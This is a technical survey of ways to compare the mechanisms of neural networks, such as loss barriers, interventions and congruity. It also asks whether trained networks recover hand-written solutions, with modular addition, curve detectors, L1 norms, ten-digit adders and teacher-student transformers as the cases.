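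This instability means that nearly identical starting weights may not lead to the same trained network. It is a smaller problem for a design that already works. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than random ones, and a working design is probably more like a pretrained network. Neither set of experiments included a hand-designed network.

### The Clock and the Pizza

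Two networks could also give the same answers by different procedures, and comparing their predictions would not reveal the difference. The best-known example comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 positions. The networks usually placed the numbers on circles, and most that did seemed to use one of two procedures.

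The Clock procedure adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. A network that stores each number as a point on the circle can calculate this from the coordinates with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This requires multiplication, which attention can provide.

The Pizza procedure takes the point midway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Doubling 15° gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. It can do so using absolute values, which relu neurons compute easily.

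The Pizza procedure works poorly for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A clock with 59 positions has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still give weak signals. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

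Zhong and colleagues compared two networks with perfect accuracy. One had ordinary attention, and the other attended equally to both input numbers whatever they were. They measured how much the strength of each network's preference for the correct answer depended on the distance between the two numbers. A score near 0 means that distance explains almost all the variation in that preference, as in the Pizza procedure, and a score near 1 means that it explains almost none. The equal-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

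They also removed all but three circles from each network. Accuracy fell to 91.4% in the equal-attention network and stayed at 100% in the other. By varying how much of the learned attention a network could use, they found a fairly sharp switch from one procedure to the other.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They downloaded the same two networks and examined the pre-relu values of first-layer neurons, grouped by the circle they work with. In both networks these values formed a filled disc, as the Pizza procedure predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. The ordinary network's values would have traced out a circle if it had already added the angles. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract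 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both types as versions of one procedure, but acknowledges low-level differences between them.

The disagreement is partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. The new evidence is strong for the first layer, where the Clock and Pizza networks were supposed to differ. The gap between 0.17 and 0.85, which concerns the networks' final outputs, remains. But the pair is now a poor example of two unrelated algorithms with the same accuracy.

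### A box in the corner

A less disputed example comes from image classifiers that can take a shortcut. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to some of the CIFAR-10 training images, in a position that depended on the image's category. A network could then classify those images using either the object or the box. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if changes to the same features of the input leave both networks' performance unaffected. This definition is looser than mechanism persistence, because two networks can use the same features but process them differently.

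They trained a network on images, 60% of which contained the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and for their own method.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in a random place | Correct box, random object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Their method | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on images without a box. The other columns show that the first network still follows the box even when it contradicts the object, while the second ignores the box. Ordinary fine-tuning had improved the first network's use of objects without removing the shortcut, much as a wrapper can leave an old skill in place.

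Lubana and colleagues' method adds two terms to the loss. One rewards a barrier on the straight line between the new network and the old one, and the other makes the network represent images with and without boxes in the same way. They chose this approach because of a pattern in their other experiments. When they fine-tuned with small steps, there was usually no barrier between the old and new networks, and both relied on the box. With large steps, a barrier appeared and the new network stopped relying on the box.

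They conjecture that if two networks have a barrier between them that no symmetry of the architecture accounts for, the networks must use different mechanisms. They proved this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The |x| network shows why the condition about symmetries is essential. Halfway between the original and the rescaled version, the input weights are (1.5, −0.75) and the output weights are (0.75, 1.5). This network returns 1.125|x|, so there is a barrier between two networks that compute the same function with the same two neurons.

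The absence of a barrier between two networks doesn't show that they work the same way inside. Suppose a linear model has two inputs that are always equal in the training data, and has to return their common value. It can use weights of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and every weighted average of the two also fits that data perfectly. There is no barrier between these two models, even though one uses only the first input and the other only the second. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of this kind, and expect them when the two mechanisms are about equally complex.

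### Small updates to language models

Developers of language models routinely fine-tune copies of the same network, so they would like a quick way to tell whether two copies still work alike. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the weights is a fairly good guide for image classifiers trained from scratch, where networks that ended up further apart had higher barriers between them. In fine-tuned language models, they found little or no relationship between distance and barrier height.

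Longer pretraining did not always help either. The most heavily pretrained version of BERT, an early language model, had the highest barriers on two of the five fine-tuning tasks. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer model, on mathematics problems. They describe the training dynamics of billion-parameter models as severely understudied, so it is unclear how far these results apply to the much larger models now in use.

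Counting how many weights changed is no more reliable, because the answer depends partly on how the computer stores them. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that has no number between 1 and about 1.008. If an update raises a weight from 1 to 1.001, rounding returns it to 1 and the weight counts as unchanged, though it would count as changed in a 32-bit copy. A finding that training left most weights alone may therefore partly reflect the number format. Changing only a few weights can also have a large effect. In one of the compiled counting networks, deleting a single weight brought back most of an old skill.

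Language models that read weights can make the same mistake. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra 210 tasks that involve building, changing or analysing small networks. They list "mistaking similar weights for equivalent behavior" among its recurring failures. In one task, the outputs of a cat and dog breed classifier had been shuffled, and Astra had to work out which output stood for which breed. It matched them by the similarity of their weights, and confusing two similar-looking breeds made it fail. In the versions that revealed at most three of the breed names, it passed 2 of 12 attempts.

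It did no better at deciding which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy. When the proposals were between 3 and 6 percentage points from the required accuracy, it passed 2 of 27 attempts.

Astra did much better when the weights alone determined the answer, passing all 15 verification problems of this kind. These include deciding whether two ReLU networks agree on every input within a certain range, and supporting the answer with a proof or an input on which they differ. So a model can check whether two small networks compute exactly the same function without relying on how closely they resemble each other.

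The failures on real photographs were also avoidable. On 30 attempts drawn from tasks where Astra had done badly, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, and Astra had passed 13. All the models could run the networks a limited number of times, but in the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, Astra had either not checked its assumptions or used a check that couldn't expose the error.

### Comparing procedures without describing them

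Interventions can show whether a network follows a particular procedure, but someone has to propose the procedure first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to test whether two networks share a procedure without first identifying it.

They start from the idea that two procedures are the same if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. No one can list all such networks, so they generate a sample by altering parts of networks A and B that don't contribute to the task, which should leave each network's procedure intact. They then check whether a variant of A is closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B. If A and B share a procedure, this should happen about half the time. If A and B use different procedures, it should usually happen.

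Closeness here means how well a linear formula can convert one network's activations into the other's. Reordering, rescaling or rotating the activations therefore makes little difference, unlike with distance between weights. The researchers repeat the comparison many times, in both directions, and calculate

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of comparisons in which variants of the same network are closer. If p is 0.5, congruity is 1, and the method can't tell the networks apart. If p is 0.95, congruity is 0.1.

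Hand-designed networks are a good test because their procedures are known. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct order, and two count to find duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

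Networks that shared a program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Congruity therefore distinguished procedures that accuracy could not, and it was intermediate for procedures that resemble each other.

Sun and Toneva then measured congruity between older language models as they completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and the Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a possible reason.

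The method depends on correctly identifying which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. A mistake could change the procedure that the method is supposed to preserve. For the language models, this information came from circuits that other researchers had found. If those circuits are misleading, like the ones Drori found by pruning, the comparison is unreliable.

Congruity also depends on how specific the procedure is. "Sort the list, then check it" describes a fairly narrow set of networks, while "return the right answer" describes every network that solves the task. Sun and Toneva proved that similar activations are weaker evidence of a shared procedure when very different networks can carry out that procedure. The same problem affects the Clock and Pizza dispute, because any two successful networks look alike under a loose enough description.

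### Choosing a measure

Which measure to use depends on what someone wants to know about the two networks.

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are the numbers close? | Distance, after allowing for symmetries | Small shifts that add up |
| Is the arrangement still there? | Zeros and repeated values | Changes in what the neurons receive |
| Can the networks be mixed? | Loss barrier | Different mechanisms with no barrier |
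| Do they give the same answers? | Disagreement on test inputs | Differences on other inputs |
| Do they rely on the same features? | Accuracy on altered inputs | Different ways of using those features |
| Is a known procedure still at work? | Interventions on its variables | Other procedures running beside it |
| Do they share an unknown procedure? | Congruity | Errors about which parts are irrelevant |

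For a designed network, interventions are the most direct choice because the designer already knows which variables to change and what effect each change should have. Congruity could be useful if training has moved those variables where the designer can't find them. However, Sun and Toneva compared separate networks rather than one network before and after training.

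## Do trained networks arrive at the solutions people write by hand?

A hand-written solution is probably stable under training if networks trained from many random starting points keep arriving at it. If they usually arrive at a different solution, training may keep pushing the hand-written one to change. Researchers have compared trained and hand-written solutions on several tasks, with mixed results.

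### Curve detectors written from scratch

One of the closest matches is in InceptionV1, an image classifier with ten neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds these detectors, then wrote their own network that does the same thing.

The first layers detect edges at various angles. Later layers combine edges into lines, and lines into curves. A curve detector has positive weights from shapes that run along its curve. For example, a detector for the top of a circle takes input from a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right.

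In his summary of the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah writes that one researcher set the new weights without looking at the original network. A small Python program filled in about 50,000 of them. This was feasible because many neurons are rotated copies of each other, which Shah estimates reduces the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

Cammarata and colleagues tested both networks on artificial curves of various sizes and angles, and the hand-written neurons responded in roughly the same way as the trained ones. The two networks share a core procedure, but Shah notes that the hand-written version was not robust to colours and textures, which the trained one could handle.

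Curve detection in the trained network was also more complicated than a family of ten neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that filled gaps in the original set and weren't apparent from individual neurons.

The researchers studied InceptionV1 closely before writing their version of its curve detectors, so they got the design from the trained network. Their success is good evidence that they understood the detectors, but weaker evidence that someone who had never seen the network would have written the same thing.

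### A loss that asks for more than the right move

In a less formal report, a researcher wrote a network's weights by hand for a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares to earn a reward. The handwritten network always chose the best move, but gradient descent later learned a very different algorithm for the problem.

Part of the reason was that the hand-written network often gave the possible moves almost equal scores, with the best move slightly ahead, while the trained network's scores were further apart. The loss rewarded wider gaps even though they didn't change which move was best.

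Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, and every extra move multiplies this by 0.9. For an agent next to the goal, stepping onto it is worth 1. Stepping away is worth 0.81, because the agent then needs two more moves. A design that scores these options 0.501 and 0.500 makes the right choice. But if the loss measures how well the network predicts what each move is worth, the two squared errors add up to about 0.35, and training will adjust the weights to reduce them.

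Increasing the output weights can widen the gap, but it can't make all the predictions right. Choosing a move requires only the direction of the goal, but predicting the move's value requires the distance, since the best move is worth 0.66 from five moves away and 0.39 from ten. Training therefore has to add a calculation of distance that the design didn't need. If the loss only rewarded confidence in the best move, larger output weights would be enough, and the rest of the design could stay the same.

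The researcher gave no measurements and offered the wider gaps as only a partial explanation.

### Three ways to add up absolute values

The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values, so an obvious design uses a separate network to compute each absolute value and adds the results. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) expected this solution and found it, but they also found two others.

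The researchers used a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to generate networks with 16 inputs and 48 hidden neurons. They could adjust how strongly it favoured simple weights over accurate ones. They ran the experiment with 33 random seeds and named the three algorithms as follows.

| Algorithm | How it handles an input x | Hidden neurons needed for 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
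| Double-sided (expected) | relu(x) + relu(−x) | 32 |
| Pudding | 2 · relu(x) − x, or its mirror image | 17 |
| Convexity | Adds up neurons with random input weights | No fixed number; always approximate |

The pudding algorithm computes absolute values by turning 3 into 6 − 3 and −3 into 0 + 3. It needs one neuron for each input and one more to subtract the sum of all the inputs. Because a relu would zero a negative sum, the last neuron adds a large constant before the relu, and the network subtracts it afterwards. This was the most common algorithm, although the networks almost always implemented it imperfectly. The convexity algorithm always appeared first in training and sometimes developed into one of the others.

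The expected solution and the pudding algorithm are two members of a larger family:

a · relu(x) + (2 − a) · relu(−x) + (1 − a) · x = |x|

Setting a to 1 gives the double-sided algorithm, setting it to 2 gives the pudding algorithm, and every value in between works equally well. If a network has a spare neuron to supply the last term, it can move gradually from one algorithm to the other without making an error, so the prediction loss doesn't keep it at the version a person would write.

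Liao and colleagues also trained a network of the same shape directly with Adam. It had a lower loss than the generated networks, but its weights showed no clear pattern. They suspect it used a messy variant of the pudding algorithm, in which several neurons with different weights jointly process one input. The readable networks came from a method that rewarded simplicity, and even that method usually produced an algorithm its inventors hadn't thought of.

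### A formula for modular addition

Training and people agree much more closely on modular addition, the clock arithmetic behind the Clock and Pizza networks. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a formula for the weights of a network that adds two numbers, n and m, on a clock with p positions. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron squares its total input. For neuron k, that input is

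cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)

The neuron's output weight for a possible answer q is cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). The three φ's are phases, which shift the waves sideways and differ from neuron to neuron.

Squaring the input multiplies the two cosines together, and the product of two cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles. After the output weight, one of the resulting terms is

½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

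If φ₃ equals φ₁ + φ₂, the phases disappear from this term. For the right answer, n + m − q is zero or a multiple of p, so the cosine is 1 in every neuron. With 1,000 neurons, these terms add up to 500. For a wrong answer, these terms mostly cancel because the neurons have different frequencies. The other terms produced by the squaring still have random phases, so they mostly cancel too. A thousand terms of the same size with random phases typically add up to about 11.

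Gromov then trained networks from random weights, some with plain gradient descent and no penalty, others with AdamW. Both methods produced periodic weights, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was close to zero for most neurons, especially with AdamW. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needed, because training could adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancelled better than they would with random phases. However, the trained weights contained some noise, which more data and longer training reduced. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) found similar agreement for sums of four numbers.

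A theorem by Morwani and others helps explain the match. As *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it, the theorem covers networks of this type with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, which is 384 on a clock with 97 positions. Every such network that maximises the margin has cosine weights and obeys the phase rule. The margin is how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's, for weights of a given overall size. Maximising it therefore leads to the handwritten design, unlike in the gridworld, where widening the gaps between scores led away from the design.

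The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches the largest margin. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the cosine weights and matching phases can emerge, but assumes infinitely small steps, training on every possible pair of numbers and suitable starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that a network learns the frequencies one after another, starting with the dominant ones.

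The theorem also allows any phases that obey the rule, and any frequency for any neuron. If a person wrote such a network with particular phases, training might preserve the pattern of waves, but there would be little reason to expect it to preserve those phases.

Gromov's formula doesn't cover everything the same network can learn. The network can learn modular multiplication, for which Gromov found no formula. For (n + m)², the formula is right only about half the time. On a clock with 97 positions, 3 and 94 both square to 9. The formula's output weights cover only one of the two, while the trained network's outputs covered both.

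### The smallest network that can add

Adding long numbers is harder than modular addition, which has a small, fixed set of possible inputs. Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 weights and Codex's had 1,644. In 2026, he opened the challenge to everyone as AdderBoard, which ranks trained and hand-written weights separately. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and the contest counts a weight once even if the network uses it in several places.

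By April 2026, the smallest hand-written adder in the ranking had 10 weights and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained adder with 57 weights. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported that an AI agent had built an adder with 5.

The hand-written networks are so small partly because they can use methods that would be hard to find through training. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, written by one contestant, describes a 36-weight entry. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten with each position, which gives every digit its place value. The network adds the two numbers, subtracts the digits it has already written and picks the largest next digit that fits into the remainder. For 47 + 38, the sum is 85, so the network writes 8, subtracts 80 and writes the remaining 5. It doesn't need to handle carries because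 it represents the whole sum as a single number.

The design's inventor doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn it, for two reasons. Holding an 11-digit sum in one number takes more precision than networks normally have in training. The design also produces very large output scores, which would probably make training unstable.

Zarechnev's trained network instead writes the sum from right to left and uses two hidden neurons to detect carries. Finding this solution took carefully chosen data, because in random sums a carry that starts in the last column and passes through nine columns of digits that add up to 9 occurs about once in 2.2 billion examples. When 80% of the early examples had many carries and this share then fell on a fixed schedule, all three runs of a 74-weight version succeeded. Only about one in ten runs of a 75-weight version had succeeded with fewer such examples and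 a less stable schedule.

Zarechnev calls the difference in size between trained and hand-written networks the "discoverability gap" and puts it at a factor of 1.43, based on a hand-written network with 40 weights. The factor would be 5.7 if the comparison used the 10-weight entry. Both figures depend heavily on the counting rules. For example, the 36-weight network has 95 weights if one counts every non-zero entry in its matrices.

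Trained and handwritten networks also have some similarities. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu (2026) trained a network whose weights for neighbouring columns ended up in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, the same place values that the 36-weight design contains. But Liu says the architecture may be "a bit cheating" because it fits the task so closely.

People also put much of the structure into Zarechnev's network, but they copied it from what training had already found. One version could place the ten digits on any ellipse, and training produced one whose two axes differed by only 0.5%. Zarechnev made the next version use a circle, which saved a weight. Repeating this process with other regularities produced a network that looks partly designed.

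Small changes to the architecture could also change the solution. Zarechnev reduced the number of weights from 67 to 57 by using one matrix where there had been two. The smaller network was just as accurate but handled carries differently. If such a small change can lead to a different method, there may be no single learned algorithm for a hand-written adder to match.

### When training provably recovers the original

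A more direct test is to let a known network, the teacher, label the data and see whether a second network, the student, ends up with the teacher's weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, proved that this happens for teachers of the form

output = σ(V × input × S)

The matrix S averages the input over a fixed number of chosen positions, V transforms the result, and σ is a relu, a leaky relu (which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero) or no activation function. One example is an image-processing layer that applies the same filters to every patch of an image and averages neighbouring patches.

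The student is a one-layer transformer whose attention depends only on position. All its weights start at zero, and it trains with very small steps on unlimited random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The labels can contain noise if it averages to zero. The sequences must be long compared with both the number of positions the teacher averages and the number of outputs it calculates at each position.

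Under these assumptions, the student's value matrix approaches V and its attention pattern approaches S. The remaining distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The weights that control attention never converge, though, because they must keep growing to push attention on the unwanted positions closer to zero, which it can never reach.

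The architecture rules out most of the equivalent solutions that ordinary transformers have. It merges the query and key matrices into one, so they can't rotate together. The attention weights for each position always add up to 1, so halving S can't compensate for doubling V.

Experiments with a teacher trained on handwritten digits broke some of the assumptions, but the match was still good. The cosine similarity between the student's value matrix and the teacher's filters rose above 0.9. The attention pattern was also similar, except at 18 of the 81 image patches. These patches were at the edges of the images and almost always blank, so the data gave the student little information about what the teacher did there.

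Recovery also requires a student that can represent the teacher. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), the training signal came entirely from a step of gradient descent, which the student could not reproduce exactly. The student instead learned normalised gradient descent, a related algorithm that rescales the step.

### What the matching cases have in common

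In modular addition and the teacher experiments, the known solution gives the right answers and also has the largest margin or the lowest loss. The gridworld design chose the right moves but predicted their values badly. The golden LSTM followed its rule exactly, but a network that fitted chance patterns in the training sample had a slightly lower loss.

The architecture must also allow few other solutions that perform equally well. Gromov's neurons square their inputs, which supplies the multiplication that the cosine solution needs. The student transformer can't offset a change of size in one matrix with a change in another. The L1 networks had more neurons than they needed, which allowed a continuous range of solutions.

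Symmetry in the task may help trained networks match handwritten solutions, because it lets a short description cover many weights. The curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, and modular addition treats every position on the clock alike. But symmetry isn't enough. The L1 norm doesn't change when its inputs swap places or change sign, and training still produced several ways to compute it.

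Even in the best cases, trained networks match hand-written solutions in pattern or procedure, but not in their exact numbers. Training produced different phases for modular addition, and the trained curve detectors handled colours and textures that the hand-written version couldn't. Training reproduced the teacher's attention only where the data contained enough information to do so.

The designer of a small network could test a design in advance by training several copies from random weights. If they all arrive at the designed procedure, further training on the same task will probably preserve it, though perhaps with different weight values. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because a design can be hard to find and still be a better solution than anything training reaches by itself. For example, training from random weights failed to find the compiled parity transformer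 even though the training objective strongly favoured it.
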